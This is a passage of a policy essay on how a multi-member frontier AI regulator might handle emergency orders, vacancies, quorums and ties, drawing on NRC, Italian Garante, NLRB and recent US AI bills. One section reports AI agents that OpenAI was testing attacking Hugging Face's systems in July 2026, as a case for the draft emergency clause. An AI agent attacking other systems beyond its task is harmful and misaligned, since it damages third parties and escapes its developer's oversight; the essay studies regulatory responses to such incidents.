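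Section 3 of the U.S. Government's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) gives the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all the commission's functions in "an emergency concerning a particular facility or materials licensed or regulated by the Commission". These include declaring the emergency, issuing orders, deciding specific policies and advising the public. The chair can delegate these functions to another member or to staff.

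In return, the chair must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the members informed "to the maximum extent possible" during the emergency, and give them a "complete and timely report" afterward. Carter explained in the White House's *Message of the President* that he also expected the commission to approve contingency plans in advance. The members therefore have most of their influence before the emergency starts.

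The plan doesn't define an emergency, limit how long one can last, or give the members a vote on what the chair has done. In ordinary business, a majority can settle doubts about whether a matter belongs to the commission. But section 3 applies "notwithstanding" that rule, so a majority probably can't use the rule to end an emergency. The members may not be able to declare an emergency either, because the plan moved that function to the chair. The plan's main safeguard against a chair who does too little is that any employee may go directly to a member about a critical safety problem.

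### The dispute after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The NRC's operations centre began monitoring a possible tsunami threat to American plants at 9:46 that morning. Jaczko's staff later said he had invoked his emergency powers at that moment.

Senator James Inhofe, the senior Republican on the committee that oversees the NRC, objected in a 6 April letter, which the NRC (2011) released with Jaczko's reply. The tsunami threat to the United States had passed on the first day, and the plan covers facilities that the NRC regulates, which did not include the Japanese plant. Jaczko had apparently made no public declaration, and Inhofe's staff learned about the emergency powers only on 28 March. Two days later they asked the offices of the four other members, and all four said that Jaczko had not told them he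 intended to use the powers.

Jaczko answered on 11 April that the operations centre needed one person in charge and that the NRC had no procedure for five members to run it. He said he had briefed his colleagues often, and that emails to the whole agency from 11 March onwards had made the response clear. But members can't tell from an email about monitoring an accident that the chair has taken over some of their functions. He added that much of what he had done, such as monitoring events and speaking for the agency, was within his ordinary powers as chair. This is a good answer to the charge that he took decisions away from the members, but it leaves unclear why he needed emergency powers.

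In a letter of 28 June to Representative Darrell Issa, Jaczko (2011) defended his reading of the plan. He wrote that for many years the NRC had not limited the emergency powers to incidents at particular American facilities. Its chair had used them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the attackers had not damaged or specifically threatened any plant the NRC regulated. Asked when he would stop using them, Jaczko replied, more than fifteen weeks after the earthquake, that the agency's involvement would end "when the crisis abates".

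The 2001 precedent is weaker than Jaczko suggested, because after that year's attacks it was reasonable to fear an attack on an American reactor. Under the NRC's regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, the power covers an emergency "involving an NRC Licensee".

The four other NRC members complained to the White House about Jaczko in October 2011. In a letter and an attached memorandum, they accused him of bullying staff and withholding information, and one example was a staff paper on Fukushima that he had ordered withdrawn. Neither document mentions emergency powers, so these were probably not their main grievance.

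Congress divided mostly by party over Jaczko's conduct. The House Oversight Committee's majority thought it had proved the critics of 1980 right. One NRC member had warned that year that the chair's new powers would often let him act "without regard to" the other members' wishes. The office of Democratic congressman Edward Markey (2011) replied that NRC guidance gives the chair "sole discretion" to declare an emergency and that Jaczko had kept his colleagues fully informed.

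In a June 2012 report, Bell, the NRC's Inspector General, concluded that Jaczko had not exceeded his authority, largely because of the 2001 precedent (World Nuclear News, *Jaczko probe concludes*). No rule required a formal declaration. The other members had not known which authority Jaczko was using, but Bell thought Jaczko had kept them well enough informed, or had at least made "reasonable efforts" (Associated Press, 2012) to do so. Jaczko responded that the report raised "nothing new of substance".

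*Why was Jaczko asked to resign?*, a post on Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog hostile to Jaczko, points to a less favourable part of the summary. Bell also found that using the powers for a foreign accident did not fit the plan's explicit wording, and the NRC's general counsel admitted that the wider reading "could be debated". So Bell cleared Jaczko on the basis of the agency's past practice rather than the plan's wording.

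Bell also looked into an allegation that Jaczko had failed to give the members a timely report on his actions, according to *Jaczko did not exceed authority on Fukushima accident, report concludes* (Dalton, 2012). The plan requires this report only after the emergency ends. Jaczko had not formally declared the emergency or set an end date, so it was hard to tell when the report was due.

Representative Lee Terry, a Republican, introduced a bill in December 2011 in response to the complaints about Jaczko. At a hearing in July 2012, printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *NRC Policy and Governance Oversight* (2013), he spoke of "previous abuse of emergency powers" and of defining them "in a more certain way". Henry Waxman, a Democrat, blamed politicians there for second-guessing the NRC and stirring up its internal quarrels.

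Federal law now has a firmer notice requirement. The U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman* requires the chair to tell the other members and four congressional committees within one day of starting to use the emergency powers, and to explain why. The members would have known by 12 March 2011 under this rule, but they still would have had no vote on whether the emergency should continue.

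The dispute is weak evidence that a chair with emergency powers will make bad decisions, because Jaczko seems to have used them mainly to monitor and advise. But it shows how long an emergency can last if the law doesn't define when it ends.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had four members in 2023. On 30 March, its president, Pasquale Stanzione, temporarily restricted the use of personal data by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. His concerns included false information about people in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check on a service for users over 13, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, according to the legal database IRIS Merlin.

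Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), a later decision in the same case, confirms that Stanzione adopted the order alone under Article 5(8) of the authority's Regulation 1/2000. This rule lets the president act in urgent cases when the members can't meet in time, but the order loses its effect unless they ratify it.

The members ratified the order on 8 April, nine days after Stanzione signed it. All four met in an extraordinary session that day. AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023) reports that they also took their first look at two documents from OpenAI in that session. They could probably have voted sooner, because they had already met the company's managers by video on 5 April.

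On 11 April the members decided together what OpenAI had to do to get the order suspended. They listed nine measures and required seven of them by 30 April, including an age check and a way for people to object to OpenAI's use of their data. This is a sensible division of work for an AI regulator, because the chair only stops the activity and the members decide the terms on which it can resume.

The case for acting without a vote was less clear. Some of the problems had existed since OpenAI released ChatGPT four months earlier, so they were not a reason to issue the order before the members could meet by video a day or two later. If urgency is the only condition for acting alone, the president judges how urgent a matter is, and the company may already have shut down its service by the time the members vote.

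### Choices for an AI regulator

An AI statute needs an emergency trigger that requires both serious harm and a reason not to wait for a vote. The trigger should cover harm in any country, as long as the regulator has authority over the developer. If it covered only domestic incidents, a chair responding to an American model that was attacking a hospital in France would have to stretch the statute's wording, as Jaczko did.

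The chair should be able to declare the emergency alone. Requiring a second member's signature would guard against a rash decision, but it would also let one unreachable colleague delay an order. A vote soon afterwards gives better protection because all the members can take part. The statute should also let any three members issue an emergency order in case the chair refuses to act.

In an emergency, the 1980 plan lets the chair issue any order the commission could. That power is too broad for an AI regulator because some orders are hard to undo. A developer can't easily recover a model it has deleted, though it can restart one after a three-day halt. The chair should therefore be able to order only temporary measures without a vote, and fines and rule changes should wait for one.

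Notice within a day was an improvement at the NRC, but an AI regulator's secretary could email the order to the members in minutes. A two-hour deadline would leave time to attach the evidence, most of which the members should already have under the information clause proposed earlier.

The order should end automatically unless the members confirm it. If it continued until they voted to end it, the chair would benefit from every absence and abstention, as happened in the Yucca Mountain dispute. After Trump v. Slaughter, the statute should also require a fixed number of votes for confirmation, so that a president can't keep an order in force by dismissing the members who oppose it.

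It is harder to decide what should happen to an order that the members reject. If the rejection made the order void from the start, a developer might ignore the order and hope the members reject it. If the order remained valid until the members rejected it, the chair could stop any developer for a few days without another member's support. The second risk is easier to limit, because the statute can keep the period short and forbid the chair from repeating the order.

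### A draft emergency clause

The following draft is for a five-member commission:

1. The chair may issue an emergency order if a frontier AI model is causing serious harm, or is likely to cause it within three days, and waiting for a vote would make the harm substantially worse. Serious harm means death, serious injury, or major damage to computer systems or essential services, in any country.
2. The order shall name the developer and the model, describe the harm and summarise the evidence.
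3. The order may require the developer to stop or restrict the model's use, disconnect it from outside networks, or delay its release. It may not impose a fine, change a rule, or require the developer to delete a model or its records.
4. Within two hours, the secretary shall send the order and the evidence to every member and open a remote vote. The secretary shall inform the legislature's oversight committees within one day.
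5. The vote closes after 24 hours, or as soon as three members have voted the same way. If neither side has three votes after 24 hours, the vote stays open until the order expires.
6. The order ends at once if three members reject it. Otherwise it expires after 72 hours unless three members have confirmed it. A confirmed order lasts up to 30 days, and the commission may renew it by vote.
7. An order that ends without confirmation remains valid for the time it was in force. The chair may not issue another order on the same facts.
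8. Any three members may issue an emergency order by remote vote. It has the same effect as a confirmed order.
9. Within 14 days after an order ends, the chair shall send the members a full report and publish a version without trade secrets or dangerous details.

A chair could still abuse this clause by halting a model for three days just before its release. The developer would lose some sales, and a rival might reach the market first. But the chair would have to put the evidence in writing, and three members could end the order within hours.

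The vote should take place on circulated papers, because a call between three members would probably count as a meeting under the Sunshine Act.

### Testing the clause on the Hugging Face attack

Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected the attack on about 11 July and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

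OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible for the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). It announced this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

The table shows what an American AI regulator with the draft clause could have done on each date, assuming it learned what the companies knew on the same day they did.

| Date | What the companies knew | What the regulator could have done | When a 24-hour vote would have closed |
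|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July | Someone was attacking Hugging Face | Warn developers and ask them to check their own systems | Sunday 12 July |
| Thursday 16 July | An AI agent had carried out the attack, but nobody knew whose | Have staff order developers to preserve records and demand documents | Friday 17 July |
| Monday 20 July | The agents were OpenAI's | Have the chair issue an emergency order, if the agents were still dangerous | Tuesday 21 July |

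An order has to name a developer, so the chair could not have used the clause before 20 July. By then the attack had been over for a week. The chair would have needed evidence that the same agents were likely to cause more harm within three days, and if OpenAI had already stopped them, the clause would not have applied.

The regulator would not have needed emergency powers on 16 July, since the delegation schedule proposed earlier already lets staff secure and demand a developer's records. It is hard to know whether using the staff's powers would have identified OpenAI's agents sooner, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected it and still took four more days to connect the attack to its own agents.

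A remote vote would therefore have been fast enough. If the secretary had opened one on 20 July, it would have closed by 21 July. Letting the chair act alone would have saved at most a day, and the attack had ended a week earlier.

The result would be different if the regulator had known on Saturday 11 July whose agents they were. The chair could have ordered OpenAI to disconnect them that day, while a vote that took the full 24 hours would have closed on Sunday, with about a day of the attack left. If an attack lasted only six hours, even a quick vote might come too late. This is a reason to keep the clause, although a developer that knew its agents were attacking another company would probably stop them without an order.

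Someone would have had to stop the agents before 11 July to prevent the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that outside reviewers examined events from 7 July onwards, a period that included many of the key steps leading to the attack. Even a chair with unlimited emergency powers could not have used them in those four days without knowing what the agents were doing.

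The regulator's main problem in July would have been a lack of information. Even the example rule above, which gives developers three days to report a serious incident, would have let OpenAI wait until 23 July, two days after it told the public. A drafter should require a first report within hours when a model may still be causing harm, with details to follow. Companies attacked by AI agents should have the same duty. If Hugging Face had reported the attack within 12 hours, the regulator could have asked every frontier developer to check its own agents by 12 July, four days before the public disclosure.

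## Keeping the regulator working through vacancies and ties

An emergency order that needs three votes within 72 hours will always lapse if the commission has only two members. Most of the voting rules discussed so far have the same weakness. If the law lets a shrunken commission act anyway, the few remaining members, usually including the chair, gain powers that the legislature meant to divide among five people.

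### How two votes can bind a commission of five

In the United States, a majority of a quorum can act for the whole body unless a statute provides otherwise. The main authority for this default is the Supreme Court's *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967). The FTC had accused a company of two violations of price discrimination law. All five members heard the arguments, but two left before the decision, and a new member who had missed the hearing declined to take part. The other three agreed on one violation and found the second by two votes to one. An appeals court refused to enforce the second finding because "Two of five is too few". The Supreme Court reversed, holding that two votes were enough because they were a majority of the three-member quorum.

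The Court allowed the FTC to follow this rule but did not require it to. Bednar and Phillips (2026), in *Commission Quorums*, report that the FTC adopted a looser rule in 2005, after its chair had repeatedly withdrawn from cases. The new quorum was a majority of the members in office who had not withdrawn.

For a five-seat commission, it matters whether the law bases the quorum on all seats or only on sitting members. The table assumes that a majority is a quorum and that a majority of those present decides.

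| Members in office | Quorum counted on seats | Quorum counted on sitting members | Fewest votes that can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 under either count |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 under either count |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 under either count |
| 2 | Impossible | 2 | 2, but only if the law counts sitting members |
| 1 | Impossible | 1 | 1, but only if the law counts sitting members |

A five-member commission can set its quorum as a majority of all seats or a majority of sitting members. With one vacancy, both rules require three members. With two vacancies, a quorum based on seats lets any of the three remaining members stop all business by staying away. With three vacancies, that rule prevents the commission from acting at all, while a quorum based on sitting members lets the last two act if they agree. With four vacancies, the sitting-member rule lets the one remaining member decide everything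 alone.

In every row, a decision needs at least two votes until only one member is left. A statute that counted sitting members but required at least two votes for every decision would therefore stop the last remaining member from deciding alone, but change nothing else. Two members could still act against the wishes of three if two of the three missed the meeting. Requiring three votes would prevent both problems, but the regulator could not make any decisions once three seats were empty.

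Congress tends to set a commission's quorum at a fixed number, while commissions that write their own rules more often base it on the number of sitting members. Of the 76 federal commissions that Bednar and Phillips studied, 41 have a quorum rule in their statute. Of those rules, 28 fix the number regardless of vacancies and four count sitting members. Where the statute is silent, nine commissions have written rules that count sitting members and six have written rules with a fixed number. We would expect this, since commissioners don't want vacancies to stop their commission from acting.

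Eight statutes require a "majority" without specifying a majority of what. An appeals court read such a clause in the Interstate Commerce Commission's statute to mean a majority of the members in office, because another clause preserved the commission's powers during vacancies. A drafter can avoid this dispute by stating how many members are required.

### The NLRB's two-member years

The NLRB has five seats and a statutory quorum of three. But it may delegate its powers to a group of three or more members, two of whom are a quorum of the group. At the end of 2007 the Board had four members and expected to lose two of them within days. According to the Supreme Court's *New Process Steel, L. P. v. National Labor Relations Board*, the four sought to preserve the Board's authority by delegating all its powers to a group of three, one of whom was about to leave. When he left, the other two claimed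 to be a quorum of the group.

Two members ran the National Labor Relations Board from 1 January 2008 to 27 March 2010 and decided almost 600 cases, according to DiVito (2014). Dorsey & Whitney's *New Process Steel LP v. NLRB* (2010) reports that five federal appeals courts accepted this arrangement and one rejected it.

The Supreme Court rejected it five to four. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the group had to keep three members for as long as it used the Board's powers. Otherwise the Board could satisfy the statute by adding a third member one minute before that person's term ended, and the quorum of three would mean nothing. Congress had also raised the Board's quorum from two to three when it enlarged the Board. The government argued that the statute's vacancy clause let the remaining members carry on, and that this served Congress's aim of an efficient Board. The majority rejected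 both arguments, according to the official summary of *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010).

The Court did not decide whether staff keep their delegated authority when the Board loses its quorum. It said in a footnote that its ruling did not cast doubt on earlier delegations to the Board's general counsel and regional directors. Appeals courts have since held that these delegations remain valid after the Board loses its quorum, provided the Board made them while it had one.

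An AI regulator's staff could therefore go on demanding records and imposing small fines after the commission lost its quorum. But the members could no longer review what the staff did, and the chair, if there was one, would still supervise the staff. Delegations could also expire under the two-year limit proposed earlier, and a commission without a quorum can't vote to renew them. If a delegation would expire while the commission lacks a quorum, the statute should extend it until 60 days after the quorum returns.

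Companies also need a way to reach a court when the regulator has no quorum. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and built up a backlog of 3,800 cases. A federal appeals court refused to let employees go straight to court, calling the missing quorum "a temporary circumstance". Bednar and Phillips propose making the initial decision of an agency's judge final when the commission has no quorum, so that the losing side can appeal to a court. An AI statute could apply the same rule to a fine that a developer has asked the commission to review.

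### The losses of 2025

Bednar and Phillips list fifteen commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and 7 October 2025. Three had lost their quorum before 2025 or had never had one. Many of the others lost theirs through dismissals. President Trump removed two of the EEOC's four members in January, which left it one short of its quorum of three. The NLRB lost and regained its quorum as courts issued orders about Gwynne Wilcox, a member Trump had dismissed. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum on 30 April, when a member resigned.

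The Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum again in March 2025. One of its three members had retired when his term ended, though the law let him stay another year, and Trump had dismissed a second member.

Other commissions kept working with one or two members because their rules allowed it:

| Commission | What happened in 2025 | Basis for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Trump dismissed three of five members in May | Its statute lets two members act for six months |
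| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Four of five members resigned | Its statute preserves the remaining members' powers during vacancies |
| National Credit Union Administration | Trump dismissed all but one member | Its own view that a sole member is a quorum |

The CPSC's six months, counted from the dismissals, ran out in November 2025. The survey predates both that and Trump v. Slaughter, which made dismissals easier, so it isn't a guide to who sits on these commissions now.

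Presidents remove members for two different reasons, as Bednar and Phillips point out. Some want to appoint their own people, and others want to stop the agency from working, as Trump did when he removed the members of the Inter-American Foundation and two other bodies that he planned to eliminate. If the quorum is based on all seats, including vacant ones, a president who wants no AI rules could remove enough members to prevent a vote. If it is based only on sitting members, a president could leave a loyal chair to write the rules alone. A drafter can't prevent both and has to decide which is worse.

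I am reluctant to treat a halt as harmless, but rules already in force remain law during one, and the next president and Senate can still restart the regulator.

The Congressional Research Service adds that a quorum requirement gives the Senate some control, because senators can deny an agency a quorum by refusing to confirm nominees, but this can slow the agency or stop it from acting.

### A chair with no colleagues

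A sole remaining member can hold all of the agency's powers. As chair, that person already runs the staff. If the law bases the quorum on the number of sitting members, that person also makes up both a quorum and a majority, and so can adopt rules, bring cases and judge them. There is no other member to recall a delegated decision, ask for a test report or publish a dissent.

The legal basis for operating with so few members is often thin. Bednar and Phillips write that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rules theoretically let it operate with one member, but the regulation they cite appears to be the SEC's, which they quote elsewhere in the article. If so, the commission has to rely on the clause in its statute that says a vacancy "shall not impair the right of the remaining Commissioners" to use its powers. The NLRB's statute has a similar clause, but it didn't give the two-member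 Board authority to act. Because that statute also sets an explicit quorum, it is harder to predict the outcome under a statute with only the vacancy clause.

A company that wanted to overturn a rule issued by the agency's only sitting member could argue that Congress created a commission so that several people would deliberate, and that at common law a body can't change its own quorum without express permission. The agency would cite a 1996 appeals court decision, Falcon Trading Group v. SEC. The SEC's rules set a quorum of three members, or all the members in office if there are fewer than three, and the court held that the SEC's general power to make rules was enough to support this quorum rule.

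Bednar and Phillips want courts to abandon that approach and base every quorum on the total number of seats, including vacant ones, when the statute doesn't specify how to count it. Their argument from Congress's purpose is good, but their common-law argument is weaker. Legal treatises disagree about how public bodies should count vacancies. Company law consistently counts every seat, but it also lets the remaining directors fill the empty ones, which members of a federal commission can't do. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on the question. A developer would therefore have a serious case against a threshold set by one person, but might have to obey it for years before learning whether it was valid.

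### Filling seats and limiting powers

The most common protection against vacancies is a holdover clause, which lets members stay after their terms end until someone replaces them. Of the 76 commissions, 58 have one, and 25 of those set a time limit. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a narrower version, under which members can stay only if their departure would leave the board without a quorum. Bednar and Phillips recommend this version for other commissions. It would suit an AI regulator, because it preserves the quorum without giving every member an indefinite term. But it can't keep a member who wants to leave or whom the president dismisses.

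Acting members would fill seats faster. The federal law on acting officials excludes the members of most commissions, though it can cover people who sit on a board because they run another agency. The Export-Import Bank, for instance, lost its quorum on 20 January 2025 and regained it on 28 February through acting appointments. Acting members would be a poor choice for an AI regulator after Slaughter, because a president could dismiss three members and install three temporary ones on the same day without a Senate vote.

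A deadline for nominations is less harmful but also less effective. The president has 180 days to nominate someone to the nuclear safety board or explain the delay to the Senate, but there is no penalty for doing neither.

Bednar and Phillips also proposed that courts block any dismissal that would leave an agency without a quorum until the Senate confirms a replacement. The proposal resembles the requirement of Senate consent that the Supreme Court struck down in Myers (1926), and it has little chance of success now.

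The remaining option is to let a small commission do some things but not others. The Railroad Retirement Board's general counsel advised in 1992 that a single member could use all the board's powers except approving certain rules and deciding appeals over benefits. A five-seat AI regulator could have a similar scale:

| Members in office | What the regulator may do |
|---|---|
| Four or five | Everything, with three votes for any binding decision |
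| Three | The same, if all three agree, except contested fines, on which the chair can't vote |
| Two | Authorise investigations and renew delegations if both agree, but adopt no rules, thresholds or fines |
| One | Run the staff and issue a 72-hour emergency order |
| None | A senior official named in the statute runs the staff, who keep their delegated powers |

With fewer than three members, nobody can confirm an emergency order, so the statute should let the regulator ask a court to extend it for up to 30 days. If only one member is left, nobody can authorise an investigation either, so developers should then have to preserve their records until 60 days after the commission can vote again.

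### Ties

An odd number of seats prevents ties only when every seat has a member who can vote. A commission of five can split two to two if one seat is vacant or if one member can't vote because of a financial interest in a developer.

Under the default rule a tied motion fails, so who benefits from a tie depends on what the motion asks for. A tie blocks a model's release if the developer needs the commission's approval, but allows it if the developer may release the model unless the commission objects. The statute should therefore specify which side needs a majority for each kind of decision, instead of leaving that to whoever words the motion.

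Another option is a casting vote, which lets the chair break ties. At Italy's four-member Garante, the chair's vote prevails when the members divide equally. That keeps an even-numbered body working, but on an American commission it would give the U.S. president an incentive to dismiss members. Suppose the chair and one ally face three opponents. If the president dismisses one opponent, the vote becomes two to two, and a chair with a casting vote wins. Without a casting vote, the president would have to dismiss two opponents for the chair to win, and if decisions required three votes, the chair and ally would still fall one short.

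The Federal Election Commission deliberately has an even number of seats, six, and no more than three members may belong to one party. Its most important decisions need four votes, so neither party alone can use election law against the other. When the commission has fewer than four members, a motion also fails under its procedures if every vote in favour comes from the same party. The drawback is that a violation can go unpunished whenever one party's members all oppose enforcement.

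This design makes sense when the members' own parties are among those they regulate. At an AI regulator, a deadlock would mainly benefit developers who wanted no new rules.

### The first months of a new regulator

A new regulator may have a chair before it has a quorum. In 1979 the White House wanted to open the National Consumer Cooperative Bank by early August, when it expected the Senate to have confirmed only 11 of the bank's 13 directors. The Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Counsel to the President* (1979) advised that seven directors were enough for a first meeting, although a lawyer at another agency thought the board couldn't act until all 13 were in place. The memorandum relied partly on the bank's resemblance to a private company, but it also observed that regulatory agencies often work with vacancies.

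Congress used a safer method for the SEC. The FTC kept its functions under the new securities laws until 60 days after a majority of the SEC's members had taken office, according to a document from the SEC Historical Society (1948). This left no gap in responsibility and gave the new members two months to prepare.

An AI statute could copy this by leaving incident reports with an existing agency until 60 days after the third member takes office. That agency would then keep handling the reports if the third member never took office. Congress created the National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers with a 13-member board, and President Obama nominated ten people to it, but the Senate committee never acted on the nominations and the board has never had a quorum.

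Until the third member takes office, the chair should have only administrative powers, such as renting offices, buying computing time and hiring testers. Even these powers can limit the later members' choices, since a chair working alone for six months could choose the chief scientist, sign a five-year computing contract and have staff draft every test protocol. The statute should limit contracts from this period to one year and end senior appointments 60 days after the commission first has a quorum, unless the members approve them.

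The commission's first votes should be to delegate powers to staff. Staff can't use powers the commission never delegated, so if a new commission lost its third member, and with that its quorum, before delegating anything, they could do very little. The statute itself should give staff the power to receive incident reports and order developers to preserve records.

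## Comparing complete designs for a frontier AI regulator

Most legislators who have drafted frontier AI laws have given the main decisions to a single official. In 2022 and 2023, senators proposed multi-member commissions to regulate digital platforms, but Congress passed none of those bills. A drafter who wants several members to vote on frontier AI therefore has to model the commission on older regulators, but can take the list of decisions from the AI bills.

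### Who decides under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill divides the work between two officials at the Department of Commerce, with no commission. An Under Secretary for AI Security writes the rules, licenses the private auditors who assess the largest developers, and can demand an extra assessment at any time. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't mention Senate confirmation.

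The Under Secretary can also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The Secretary alone can order a developer to stop or restrict work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

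A provisional order can last 45 days, 15 times as long as the 72-hour order a chair could issue alone under the emergency clause proposed earlier. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If the developer and the Secretary both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed.

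Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to show a judge the evidence. The bill limits this by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

The provisions on emergency orders contain no similar check on a Secretary who does nothing. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Congress must receive a copy of any emergency order within three days of its issue, but these provisions don't require the Secretary to give a written reason or report to anyone when deciding not to issue one.

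A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes the more basic complaint that the bill says little about setting up and funding the Under Secretary's office, and predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". That is one critic's forecast, but an official with 180 days to write three sets of rules would need staff quickly.

By December 2026 the bill had not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a summary of the new version on 19 November but not its full text. The new version would let states keep stricter laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when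 unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that the same two representatives released in June 2026. That draft would have given much of the work to the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed CAISI's director, who would have received incident reports and licensed the auditors. The later bill moved these powers to a new office but still gave them to one person.

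The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which makes the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer would have good reason to challenge a Homeland Security shutdown order in court.

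Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from an official's mistake, but a judge has no staff to test models and can't act until the department brings a case.

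A few proposals would create a new agency. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both plans but not who would lead either agency. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, would create a National AI Charter Authority advised by a council of state attorneys general (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)).

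*A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026), a private proposal, sets out the clearest plan for a commission. It proposes a Federal AI Safety Commission with the power to certify frontier models and, like the Federal Reserve Board, seven members serving fourteen-year terms. Lumiere published the draft in April 2026, before Trump v. Slaughter was decided, and fourteen-year terms would now give the members little protection from dismissal.

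### State laws, the European Union and earlier bills

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts oversight in an office of the state's Department of Financial Services. A superintendent chosen by the governor runs the department, and the attorney general sues developers that break the law. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which summarizes Trahan and Obernolte's bill, lists the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of state laws the bill was meant to override. It doesn't list SB 813 and AB 1405, California bills about private auditors and certifiers. Any bill from California's 2025–26 session that had not passed by the end of November 2026 has to start again.

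The European Union's AI Board only advises. Each member state sends one representative, and one of them chairs it. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, but it is a department of the European Commission, which has the legal power to fine developers or restrict a model. The Commission's 27 members decide by majority vote. Because they are responsible for every area of EU policy and can delegate decisions to one commissioner or to officials, the AI Office does most of the work in practice.

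California came closest to creating an AI commission in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations drafted by a state agency, including changes to the thresholds. Members of American commissions likewise vote on rules that staff draft, but this board would have had no say over individual models.

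| Law or bill | Who decides | Who picks the head or chair | Main gap or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary on rules and auditors; Secretary of Commerce on emergency orders | President nominates the Secretary, who appoints the Under Secretary | No duty to explain a decision not to issue an emergency order |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Director of CAISI on auditors | Secretary of Commerce | Its sponsors replaced it in July 2026 |
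| SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | State attorney general chooses private bodies, which certify models | Voters elect the attorney general | No public official votes on a model |
| AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | A state agency registers AI auditors | Governor appoints the agency's head | No power over models |
| RAISE Act | Financial Services office; attorney general sues | Governor, with the state senate's consent | No approval before release |
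| EU AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office; AI Board advises | European Parliament elects the Commission's president; the AI Board's chair is a national representative | Doesn't specify who heads the AI Office |
| Digital Platform Commission Act (Senator Michael Bennet, 2022 and 2023) | Five-member commission; chair runs the staff, apparently on the FCC's pattern | President | Apparently no way for members to force a vote |
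| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, 2023) | Five-member commission that would license large platforms | President | Written for platforms, not for testing models |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nine-member board approves an agency's regulations | Governor appoints five members and legislative leaders four | Apparently doesn't specify who chairs |

### A case to test the designs

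The three designs below are constructions. No regulator uses any of them in full, but each combines parts that real regulators have used.

The test case is a developer's request for clearance to release a model, which American law doesn't currently require. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that gave the government 30 days of access to certain models before release but expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). CAISI already tests unreleased models under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A clearance law would add the power to stop a release.

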